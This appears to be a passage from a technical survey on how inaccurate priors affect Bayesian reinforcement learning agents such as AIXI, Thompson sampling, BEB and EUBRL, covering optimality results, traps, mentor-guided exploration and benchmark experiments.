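Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it cares only about its first $m$ rounds. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. A modified machine reads the first $m$ bits of its program as instructions, one for each round. If the bit for a round is 1, the machine swaps 0 and 1 before it passes the action to the original machine. These bits are random under the prior, so the original machine is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore believes that its choices don't affect its rewards. Every policy is optimal, so AIXI's behaviour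 depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The modified machine is designed for a specific $m$, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer on the same machine.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy almost perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards after the first 459 rounds have less than 1% of the total weight. There are only finitely many histories of that length, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the agent following the policy in all of them. Its value then differs from the policy's by less than 0.01 in every environment.

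This undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if the same prior defines both the agent and the test. Suppose instead that the test uses a different prior, which puts 99% of its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action, $a$, and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Other test priors can bring the score of a policy that does nothing arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Even if the test stays fixed, giving AIXI a dogmatic prior can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest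 possible.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. Suppose a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two policies choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever for $\pi$'s choice and 0 forever for the rival's. Since $\pi$ does better there, the rival does not dominate it.

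### Giving up too early without a dogmatic prior

These results rely on priors designed to cause trouble, but AIXI can stop exploring too early even without such a prior. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An asymptotically optimal agent may make mistakes early on, but the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current position.

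*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the problem with a much smaller set of environments. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and an uncertain one, which gives 0 until some unknown round, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the rewards of 1 never starting, 1/4 to them starting in round 0, 1/12 to round 1, and ever smaller probabilities to later rounds.

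Testing the uncertain action at once has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing it, so the agent does explore early in its life. Now suppose a test fails in round 100. The probability that the action will never pay is then 102/103, and a further test is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}(0.9 \times 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

so the agent never tests it again. By the same calculation, a failure in round 9 or any later round is enough to end exploration. If the uncertain action in fact starts to pay in round 101, the agent loses half a unit of reward in every round from then on. Nothing in this prior punishes exploration beyond the reward that the agent gives up during a test.

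Choosing a better universal machine cannot solve this problem entirely. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter about strong asymptotic optimality, which requires a policy's value to converge to the best value with probability one. For any tolerance below 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to end up within that tolerance of the best value in every computable environment. The theorem applies to AIXI because its policy is deterministic whichever machine defines its prior.

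Leike and Hutter trace the difficulty to discounting, as Brezzi and Lai did for bandits. However, they note that in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get back to any state, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes asymptotically optimal if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

### Adding exploration

Thompson sampling avoids the trap because it sometimes acts on environments that the agent considers unlikely. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that keeps each drawn environment for one effective horizon before drawing again. It proves that, given a grain of truth, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero. The posterior probability of the true environment almost surely stays bounded away from zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment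 from time to time and acting well in it. False environments that predict higher value lose posterior probability once the agent has tested the prediction.

With the dogmatic prior at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 100 out of every 101 draws produce the punishing environment, and the agent follows $\pi$. The remaining draw comes from the original mixture. If the best policy for that environment departs from $\pi$, the agent does too, and can discover that there is no punishment. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each draw lasts 459 rounds, so the agent waits about 46,000 rounds on average for a draw from the original mixture, whereas AIXI would never depart from $\pi$.

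Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence, and the convergence is only in expectation. In one of their examples, the agent makes a pointless check infinitely often, though increasingly rarely. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time. Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose a bandit has 1,001 arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.999, one unknown arm among the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, because that arm is not the best in any possible environment. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses about 500 in reward while searching for the arm that gives 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses 1 over the same 1,000 rounds.

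Other agents explore when they expect to learn from it. BayesExp, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses, starts a burst of exploration whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a gradually shrinking threshold. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. With a bounded horizon, Inq's value converges to the best possible value with probability one in every computable environment.

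Kim and Lee use a simpler method. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling the environment, and it takes random actions with a small probability that never decreases. If its predictors include the true distribution of its own future rewards, which is the grain of truth condition for AIQI, it eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of the best value. Their theorem guarantees a tolerance of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ only if the agent acts randomly in no more than one round in 10,000.

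### When a mistake is irreversible

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If the agent is in a trap where every action gives reward 0, all policies are equally good and it counts as optimal. Regret includes the loss from entering the trap, because it compares the agent with one that acted well from the start. Leike and colleagues therefore prove that average regret per round goes to zero only for environments where the agent can recover from mistakes. Even after following the worst possible policy for a long time, it must be able to regain nearly everything by switching to the best one. They also need conditions on discounting. If $\gamma$ is constant, the agent's horizon never grows, so recovery would have to become ever faster, which excludes many otherwise harmless environments.

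Cohen and colleagues show that traps are more than a technical exception. They assume that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever, and show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then try everything again and again. Suppose it tried some course of action only finitely often. Some computable environment has looked exactly like the true one so far, but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent must be optimal in every computable environment, including this one, so it has to try again.

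If one of those courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, such an agent will either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

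In such an environment, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring may save it, and Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable. But Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that the prior determines whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them. For example, a dogmatic prior could make it obey a policy that leads into a trap.

Both papers propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. The Mentee agent of Cohen and colleagues hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

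Ebtekar and Cohen's agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also lets the mentor explore for periods that start at random, with probability 1/10 in round 1,000 and 1/100 in round one million.

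This agent's performance guarantee depends on the prior only through $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. Mixing in a dogmatic environment with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ divides $w_\mu$ by at most 200, which adds at most 5.3 to this logarithm. This raises the bound on the agent's shortfall, but the average shortfall per round still goes to zero. The agent therefore has a form of protection against bad priors that AIXI lacks, although the guarantee compares it only with its best mentor.

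Protection against dangerous actions is more sensitive to the choice of machine. $L$ must be at least $2^{K+C}$ for the agent never to be the first to cause a given catastrophe, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the catastrophe and $C$ is a constant. If that program is ten bits longer on another machine and $C$ is the same, the required $L$ is 1,024 times as large. A larger $L$ also makes the agent more cautious about harmless novelties.

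### Is there a natural machine?

One objection to Leike and Hutter is that nobody would choose a machine designed to give high prior weight to punishment for departing from $\pi$. On an ordinary machine, a program that rewards every departure from $\pi$ forever should be about as short as one that punishes every departure forever, so their effects on the agent's choices would roughly cancel out. Legg and Joel Veness suggested a related idea in 2013, a symmetric prior under which a random policy has an intelligence score of 1/2. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and they do not show that a machine chosen for other reasons would produce a dogmatic prior.

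It is harder to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translators between a candidate and some reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because the modified machine needs $m$ extra bits to run the original one. But the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only seven extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is short if $\pi$ is simple. A limit on translator length would therefore have to be very strict to exclude a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010 by letting machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

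Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a second prior over these machines and proves that this gives the same class of priors as single machines do. Averaging with suitable weights can therefore also produce every dogmatic prior that comes from a universal machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers could agree on a machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because each expects the others to make it. If that machine can run the programs used in the proofs through short interpreters, the constants in the results stay small. This is a reasonable answer for prediction, where the bounds matter and the constants are the only obstacle. For AIXI, an agreed machine would make intelligence scores comparable, but Lattimore and Hutter's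 theorem would still apply.

Another option is to accept only conclusions that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in algorithmic information theory. It works well for prediction, but it allows few conclusions about what AIXI does, because for almost any computable behaviour, some universal prior makes AIXI behave that way over the rounds that matter to the agent.

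One can still use AIXI as a standard relative to a stated prior, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does. Leike and Hutter accept this use, but call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. The standard then depends on the case for the prior, because an agent that does nothing also comes close to the maximum under some universal prior. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues extend the theory to agents that also predict their own actions. They prove that, given a grain of truth, these agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs. The agents' prior favours worlds with short descriptions, and a world of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one of dissimilar agents. The agents therefore start out expecting others to behave somewhat as they do, which can lead them to cooperate where standard game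 theory predicts they would not.

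## How badly can Bayes-optimal exploration do in one particular environment?

If an agent meets many environments from a stable source, a slightly wrong prior costs it little on average. Let $p$ be the agent's prior and $q$ the actual distribution of environments. Let $\varepsilon$ be their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and write $V^\pi(\theta)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps in environment $\theta$. This total lies between 0 and $H$, so its average under $p$ is within $H\varepsilon$ of its average under $q$. If $\pi_p$ is the best policy for $p$ and $\pi_q$ is the best policy for $q$, then

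$$\mathbb{E}_q V^{\pi_p} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p V^{\pi_p} - H\varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p V^{\pi_q} - H\varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q V^{\pi_q} - 2H\varepsilon.$$

Each switch between the two distributions lowers the expected return by at most $H\varepsilon$, and the middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher expected return than $\pi_p$ under $p$. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ on average. With 100 steps and a distance of 0.01, that is 2 units of reward out of a possible 100.

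Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 in each of the next 100 steps, and the other leads to nothing. The agent's prior gives both doors the same chance of being the good one, and it happens to choose the left. If the left door is good only 49% of the time, the agent earns 49 on average, which is 2 less than it would have earned by choosing the right.

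This bound is nearly useless for a single fixed environment $\theta$. A distribution that puts all its probability on $\theta$ is at distance $1-p(\theta)$ from the prior, so the bound becomes $2H(1-p(\theta))$. The agent can lose at most $H$, so the bound helps only if the prior gives $\theta$ a probability of more than one half.

Liu and Li's inequality gives a better bound by limiting regret in $\theta$ to the Bayesian regret divided by $p(\theta)$. It holds because Bayesian regret is a sum of nonnegative terms $p(\theta)R_H(\theta,\pi)$, so no single term can exceed the total. Some bandit algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{KH}$ in every environment with $K$ arms. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of any policy, so its Bayesian regret is also at most of this order, and its regret in $\theta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{KH}/p(\theta)$. With two arms and 10,000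 rounds, and leaving out the constant, this bound is about 1,400 if $p(\theta)$ is 0.1. If $p(\theta)$ is 0.01, it is about 14,000, which is more than the agent could lose. Over a million rounds, the bound for $p(\theta) = 0.01$ is about 0.14 per round. The loss per round therefore shrinks as the horizon grows in any environment with positive prior weight, but this can take a very long time if the weight is small.

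Under a continuous prior, $p(\theta)$ is zero for every single environment, so the Bayesian regret only limits how probable bad environments are as a group. Environments with a regret of at least $r$ have a combined prior probability of at most the Bayesian regret divided by $r$. If the Bayesian regret is 20, environments with a regret of 200 or more make up at most 10% of the prior, but the agent's actual environment may be one of them.

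In the earlier example with a safe and a risky arm, the agent's loss is small on average but large in one environment. The prior gives environment B, in which the risky arm is excellent, a probability of only 0.0001, so the agent never tries that arm in 1,000 rounds. Suppose B actually occurs 1% of the time. The distance between the prior and the true distribution is then 0.0099, so the agent loses at most 19.8 on average compared with the best policy for the true distribution. Compared with an agent that always knows the better arm, it loses 400 whenever B occurs, but only 4 on average.

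### Too greedy for a guarantee in every environment

Some guarantees do without an average over environments. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in Markov decision processes) if, in every MDP, it acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must satisfy

$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t) \ge V^*(s_t) - \tau$$

on all but $m$ steps. Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at step $t$, $\tau$ is the tolerance, and $m$ is a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon, $1/\tau$ and $1/\delta$. The $m$ bad steps can come at any time. Like asymptotic optimality, the definition ignores the cost of having entered a trap. Algorithms with this guarantee, such as R-max, usually treat an action that they have rarely tried in some state as if it were extremely valuable, and so keep trying it until they have enough data.

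*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) argues that Bayes-optimal exploration is too greedy to be PAC-MDP. The paper considers an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans $H$ steps ahead. Let $\alpha_0$ be the number of times the agent has observed the result of a given action in a given state, including the imaginary observations in its prior. One more observation changes its predicted probabilities for the next state by at most $2/(1+\alpha_0)$ in total. The value of learning within the next $H$ steps therefore shrinks about as fast as $1/\alpha_0$, while the typical error in an average of $n$ observations shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eventually the agent stops testing the action, even though its estimate may still be wrong by more than it expects to gain from further tests.

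The proof uses a bandit with two arms and an agent that scores the uncertain arm by its average reward plus an exploration bonus. Suppose the bonus is $1/n$ after $n$ pulls. The uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other arm always gives a known reward of 0.703. The uncertain arm is better on average, but it has a 16% chance of failing at least eight times in 22 pulls. Its score is then at most $14/22 + 1/22$, or 0.68, so the agent has switched to the known arm by this point. It never switches back, because an arm's score doesn't change while the agent isn't pulling it. With eight failures in 22 pulls, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{22}$ would have given a score of 0.85 and kept the agent on the better arm. Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ by some fixed power of $n$, there is a problem of this kind in which the agent has a more than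 15% chance of staying with the worse arm forever.

Bad luck alone can cause this failure, even when the prior is quite reasonable. The loss in the proof is small, however. Consider an agent that plans six steps ahead and uses the bonus recommended in Kolter and Ng's theory, $2H^2/(1+\alpha_0)$. It has to pull the arm about 110,000 times before the argument applies, and it then loses about 0.00065 per round. Kolter and Ng call the example fairly extreme. The example rules out a guarantee that holds for every tolerance, however small, but it does not show that a Bayesian agent with a good prior will lose much.

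They also prove that an agent that plans with its current average model and adds the recommended bonus is within $\tau$ of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about $SAH^6/\tau^2$ steps, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. They call this method Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). Typical PAC-MDP bounds at the time were about $S^2AH^6/\tau^3$. With five states and $\tau = 0.1$, BEB's bound is 50 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

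However, the two bounds use different standards. BEB's bound measures value according to the agent's own beliefs, so a wrong prior can make it easier to satisfy. If the prior is equivalent to more than $4H^3/\tau$ observations of every action in every state, further learning could add little value by the agent's own beliefs, and BEB meets the standard from its first step. At $H=6$ and $\tau=0.5$, the threshold is 1,728 imaginary observations per state and action. The agent could then hold completely wrong beliefs, follow them almost without change, and still count as near-optimal by this standard.

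### Finding the best arm and earning reward

A Bayes-optimal agent can do much worse than a frequentist method even when its prior is correct. Komiyama (2022), in *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification*, considers an agent that divides $T$ samples among several arms and then recommends one. Rewards during sampling do not count. The agent's loss, called simple regret, is the expected difference between the best arm's mean reward and that of the recommended arm.

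For any fixed set of arms, this loss can fall exponentially with $T$, as it does under successive rejects, a frequentist method that samples the remaining arms equally and drops the worst one at the end of each phase. Averaged over a continuous prior, the loss can fall only about as fast as $1/T$. With $T$ samples, an agent cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The prior gives such near-ties a probability of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and a wrong recommendation in one of them loses about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Near-ties therefore contribute about $1/T$ to the average loss that the Bayes-optimal agent minimises, and this contribution dominates the average.

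Komiyama's example has three arms with means 0, 0 and $\Delta$, and normally distributed rewards with variance 1. The agent has a flat prior, which favours no value over any other, and starts by sampling each arm once. Suppose the first sample from the best arm is −5. The agent's posterior for that arm is then normal with mean −5 and variance 1, so the agent believes there is only about a 3 in 10 million chance that the arm's mean is above zero. The other two arms are tied, so comparing them further can remain useful. Komiyama proves that if the best arm's first sample is low enough and the averages of the tied arms stay close to zero, the agent never samples the best arm again. It divides the remaining samples between the tied arms and recommends one of them.

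The probability of such a bad start falls only as a power of $T$. The Bayes-optimal agent's loss in this environment therefore cannot fall exponentially, and the ratio of its loss to that of successive rejects grows without limit. This happens because a rare, severe underestimate of a clearly better arm adds so little to the average loss that the agent does not use samples to guard against it. Komiyama gets essentially the same result when each arm's prior is centred on its true mean, so the choice of prior does not explain the failure.

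Komiyama's theorem concerns the limit of very large $T$. The proof requires a first sample so low that the lower bound shrinks as a power of $T$ above 380, which puts it below $10^{-1000}$ at 1,000 samples. A simulation is more informative about what happens after a bad start. Komiyama used means of 0, 0 and 0.5, made the first reward of the best arm unusually low, and ran an approximation to the Bayes-optimal algorithm 1,000 times for each value of $T$. The approximation's loss did not approach zero even for large $T$, while that of successive rejects did. In a considerable share of the runs, the best arm received less than 5% of the samples. An exact tie between two arms is also unusual, and Komiyama conjectures that the Bayes-optimal agent's loss falls exponentially in almost all other environments.

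The results are better if rewards count while the agent learns. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies an agent with $n$ rounds, no discounting and normally distributed rewards. The agent pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index. In this setting, an arm's index is the largest amount that could be subtracted from each of its rewards with the arm still worth playing, if the agent could stop at any time before the horizon.

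Without discounting, the index strategy is only close to Bayes-optimal. Suppose two rounds remain, the first arm's posterior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second arm's has variance 1/2. The index strategy chooses the second arm if its posterior mean is above about 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal agent chooses it only if that mean is above about 0.116. In Lattimore's simulations with two arms and short horizons, the two strategies were almost indistinguishable.

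Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the best arm's mean and arm $i$'s mean. Lattimore proves that, with a flat prior, the index strategy's regret in every environment is at most a constant times the sum of $\Delta_i + (\log n)/\Delta_i$ over all suboptimal arms. This matches, up to a constant, the bound for UCB, a standard frequentist algorithm that adds a margin of error to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. In the worst case over all possible means, the index strategy's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{Kn\log n}$ for $K$ arms, plus a term for trying each arm once. This is larger than the best possible order by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Lattimore also proves both guarantees for the exact Bayes-optimal policy when there are two arms.

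These results are compatible with those of Kolter and Ng because the agents plan over different horizons. Kolter and Ng's agent always looks $H$ steps ahead, however much data it has, while Lattimore's plans for all its remaining rounds. When Lattimore's agent has pulled an arm $n_i$ times and many more rounds than that remain, the index adds a bonus to the arm's average that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, slowly enough to keep the agent exploring. The bonus disappears near the horizon, so Lattimore has to show that the agent learns enough in the first half of the rounds to act well in the second.

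Komiyama's result differs because it uses a different objective. For the index strategy, the chance of a bad failure appears to be of order $(\log n)/n$. Such a failure causes regret proportional to $n$, so it adds only about $\log n$ to the expected regret, which the bound already allows. If the agent's only task is to recommend an arm at the end, the same chance of failure is far worse than the exponentially small one that successive rejects achieves.

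The finite-time guarantee requires the flat prior. For any other Gaussian prior with positive variances, Lattimore proves only that regret is of order $\log n$ in the limit, as the horizon $n$ grows and the agent plans for each horizon. A wrong prior can therefore cause large regret at finite horizons. Suppose the agent is almost certain that one arm has a mean of 0, and its prior for the other arm's mean has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.2. This prior carries only as much information as 25 observations. Trying the second arm once lowers the expected reward by 1. Even if one pull revealed the arm's true mean, knowing it would raise the expected reward by only about $1.07 \times 10^{-8}$ per round, because the prior makes a positive mean so unlikely. The agent will therefore not try the arm with fewer than about 94 million rounds left. If the arm's true mean is 1 and the agent has a million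 rounds, it never tries the arm and loses a million units of reward.

Lattimore expects finite-time results for wrong priors to be quite negative in general. If a prior makes regret unusually small when one arm is best, regret must be much larger when another arm is best, and the Bayesian algorithm cannot prevent this.

### How long the prior's bias lasts

In an MDP, one can follow the prior's influence on each estimate exactly. Suppose the agent has a Dirichlet prior over the possible next states after some action, worth $\alpha_0$ imaginary observations, and has tried the action $n$ times. Ma and Lee write the error in its predicted probabilities as

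$$P_n - P = \frac{n}{n+\alpha_0}\,(\hat P - P) + \frac{\alpha_0}{n+\alpha_0}\,(P_0 - P),$$

where $P$ is the truth, $P_n$ the agent's prediction, $\hat P$ the observed frequencies and $P_0$ the prior's prediction. The part with $\hat P$ is ordinary sampling error, and the part with $P_0$ is the bias from the prior. If $\alpha_0$ is 20, the prior has half the weight after 20 tries, 10% after 180 and 1% after 1,980. Suppose the true probability of some next state is 0.5 and the prior predicts 0.9. The prior's bias is then larger than the typical sampling error until the agent has tried the action 256 times.

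To turn this into a bound on regret, one has to know that the agent will try the action often enough. Ma and Lee's algorithm, EUBRL, makes sure of this with its rewards for uncertainty. They prove that with suitable settings, its regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + (1+\Lambda_P)\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \Lambda_R\frac{SA}{1-\gamma},$$

apart from logarithms. $\Lambda_P$ measures the strength of the prior for transitions. If the prior gives every possible next state the same number of imaginary observations, $\Lambda_P$ is that number. $\Lambda_R$ plays the same role for rewards and also grows with the size of the rewards that the prior predicts.

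Because $\Lambda_P$ and $\Lambda_R$ do not multiply $T$, the prior adds an amount to the bound that hardly grows with $T$. But this amount can matter for a long time. In a problem with five states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the part of the bound that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ overtakes the part with $\Lambda_P$ after about 20,000 steps if the prior counts as one observation of each next state, and after about 605,000 steps if it counts as ten. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they mainly show how the time grows with the strength of the prior.

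The guarantee also requires the designer to make the reward for uncertainty large enough to outweigh any bias the prior might cause, so a stronger prior requires more exploration. The agent's uncertainty about an action must also shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same threshold as in Kolter and Ng's theorem. One common prior for rewards, the normal-gamma distribution, can violate this condition. With this prior, the agent estimates the noise from the data, so if rewards have no noise, its uncertainty can shrink as fast as $1/n$ and the proof no longer works. Ma and Lee still use this prior in their experiments because it adapts better to environments with different amounts of noise.

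They also construct a case in which a confident prior makes EUBRL stay with the worse of two arms. The algorithm gives each arm the score

$$(1-u)\,\hat r + u\,v, \qquad u = \frac{v}{v_{\max}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the arm's estimated mean, $v$ is the agent's uncertainty about it, here the variance of its belief, and $v_{\max}$ is the uncertainty at the start. Both arms have the prior Beta(100,100), so the agent is confident that each succeeds about half the time. Before any pulls, $u$ is 1 and both arms score only 0.0012. The agent chooses at random. Suppose it picks the worse arm and the pull fails. Its uncertainty about this arm falls slightly, so the estimated mean of 0.4975 now gets a weight of about 0.5%. That is enough to triple the arm's score to 0.0037, while the untried arm stays at 0.0012. The agent pulls the same arm again, which raises its score further.

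If the true success rates are 0.9 and 0.4, the agent has about an even chance of starting with the worse arm, and it will then almost certainly stay there and lose 0.5 per round. The prior alone doesn't explain this, because it treats both arms alike. An agent that took the arm with the higher estimate would switch after the first failure, because the untried arm's estimate is 0.5 and the other's is 0.4975. EUBRL stays because its score leaves out the estimated mean of an arm it has never tried. The reward for uncertainty should compensate for this, but the strong prior makes it far too small. Ma and Lee conclude that both the prior and the scaling of that reward are vital. They set the scaling factor to 1 in this example, and a much larger one would have led the agent to try the other arm.

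### Experiments with inaccurate priors

Researchers have mostly tested wrong priors on very small problems. A popular one is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent a step to the right, and the other returns it to the leftmost state for a small reward. The agent earns a much larger reward for staying at the right end. With probability 0.2, it takes the action it did not choose. The best policy is to always go right, but an agent that explores too little may settle for the small reward.

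Kolter and Ng ran BEB on this chain for 5,000 steps, with 500 trials for each prior. Their wrong prior made all five next states equally likely after any action, although only two are possible. BEB did well when this prior was weak but earned less reward when it was strong. The strongest version counted as 25 observations for each action in each state. With that prior, after 25 attempts to move right from one state, the agent would typically estimate the probability of success at only 0.5, when it is actually 0.8. The prior also shrinks BEB's bonus, so the agent has a poor model and less incentive to improve it. Kolter and Ng saw little sign of BEB settling permanently on a worse policy. They also found that the bonus their theory requires was far too large in practice. At $H=6$ the theory sets the numerator of the bonus to 72, but 2.5 worked best.

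*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) compared five algorithms on the same chain over 1,000 steps, with 100,000 runs for each setting. BEB and BOLT approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, BOLT by planning as if it had already seen a few extra favourable outcomes. POT, the paper's own algorithm, is greedier than both, because it ignores future observations that its current beliefs make very unlikely. For example, if it believes a transition has a probability of at most 1%, it may ignore futures in which it sees that transition three times. MBIE-EB and VBRB aim at PAC-MDP guarantees and explore more. The table gives total rewards for agents with almost no prior knowledge, after tuning each algorithm's exploration parameter. The best policy earns about 368.

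| Algorithm | What it aims to approach | Average total reward | 10th percentile of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POT | A simplified Bayes-optimal policy | 347.5 | 309.8 |
| BOLT | The Bayes-optimal policy | 345.7 | 306.8 |
| BEB | The Bayes-optimal policy | 342.3 | 302.0 |
| MBIE-EB | The best policy in the true MDP | 336.5 | 298.6 |
| VBRB | The best policy in the true MDP | 326.4 | 278.6 |

When Kawaguchi and Araya-López gave the Bayesian algorithms increasingly strong versions of the uniform prior, the ranking reversed. VBRB, which had been last, appeared best, and POT was worst. They attribute this to greediness. An algorithm that relies on its beliefs to avoid unnecessary exploration does well if those beliefs are reasonable and does worst if they are not. They suggest choosing an algorithm according to how much one trusts the prior.

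The averages are precise, with standard errors of about 0.1, but they come from a single environment and one kind of wrong prior. The chain also penalizes excessive exploration only slightly, as Kawaguchi and Araya-López acknowledge. VBRB might lose its advantage in a problem where exploration sacrifices a lot of reward.

Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such tests more systematic. Researchers had usually picked a few MDPs by hand and written a prior for them. Castronovo and colleagues object that whoever writes such a prior already knows the hidden transition probabilities. Their protocol instead uses two distributions over MDPs. The agent receives one as its prior and can prepare with it offline before acting. The benchmark then draws many MDPs from the other distribution and measures the agent's average reward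 in them. Castronovo and colleagues call the prior accurate if the two distributions are the same. Their published software covers three test problems with two priors each and compares seven algorithms, including their computing time.

This design separates a bad algorithm from a bad prior, which a test on one hand-picked MDP cannot do. But it still measures average performance. If the agent does terribly in one environment in 1,000, a sample of 500 MDPs has a 61% chance of containing no such environment.

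Total variation distance is also a crude measure of a prior's inaccuracy in such a benchmark. A uniform Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to the set of MDPs in which an action can never lead to some of the states. If every test problem is like this, as the chain is, the distance between the prior and the test distribution is 1, and the $2H\varepsilon$ bound is useless. But a weak uniform prior did little harm on the chain, because its weight in the agent's estimates, $\alpha_0/(n+\alpha_0)$, falls quickly with experience.

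Newer experiments use harder problems but mostly avoid wrong priors. Ma and Lee tuned the strength of the Dirichlet prior over eight values, from 1 down to $10^{-8}$, and reported results for the best settings. On a version of the chain with rewards ten times as large, EUBRL earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, or 347.3 on the scale of the 2013 comparison. POT had already reached 347.5, so the chain no longer separates good algorithms.

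Ma and Lee's harder tests include two informal comparisons between priors. The first uses DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent must make a long series of moves, each with a small penalty, to reach a distant reward. On a noisy version that can have several competing sources of reward, they ran EUBRL with a cautious prior and with one that encouraged more exploration, using 20 random seeds. EUBRL solved the task every time with the more exploratory prior. The second comparison uses LazyChain, a long corridor where the agent can also avoid all penalties by doing nothing. EUBRL needed fewer steps and succeeded more often with a prior that assumes movement works the same way in every state, but that assumption is broadly correct in this corridor. Ma and Lee did not test the same prior where movement differs from place to place.

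## How much does a wrong prior cost Thompson sampling?

Thompson sampling sometimes acts as if an environment the agent considers unlikely were the true one, so a wrong prior usually only delays learning. But the delay can be longer than the agent's horizon. In the earlier example, the agent has 1,000 rounds and a prior probability of one in 10,000 that the risky arm is excellent, so Thompson sampling has about a 90% chance of never trying that arm.

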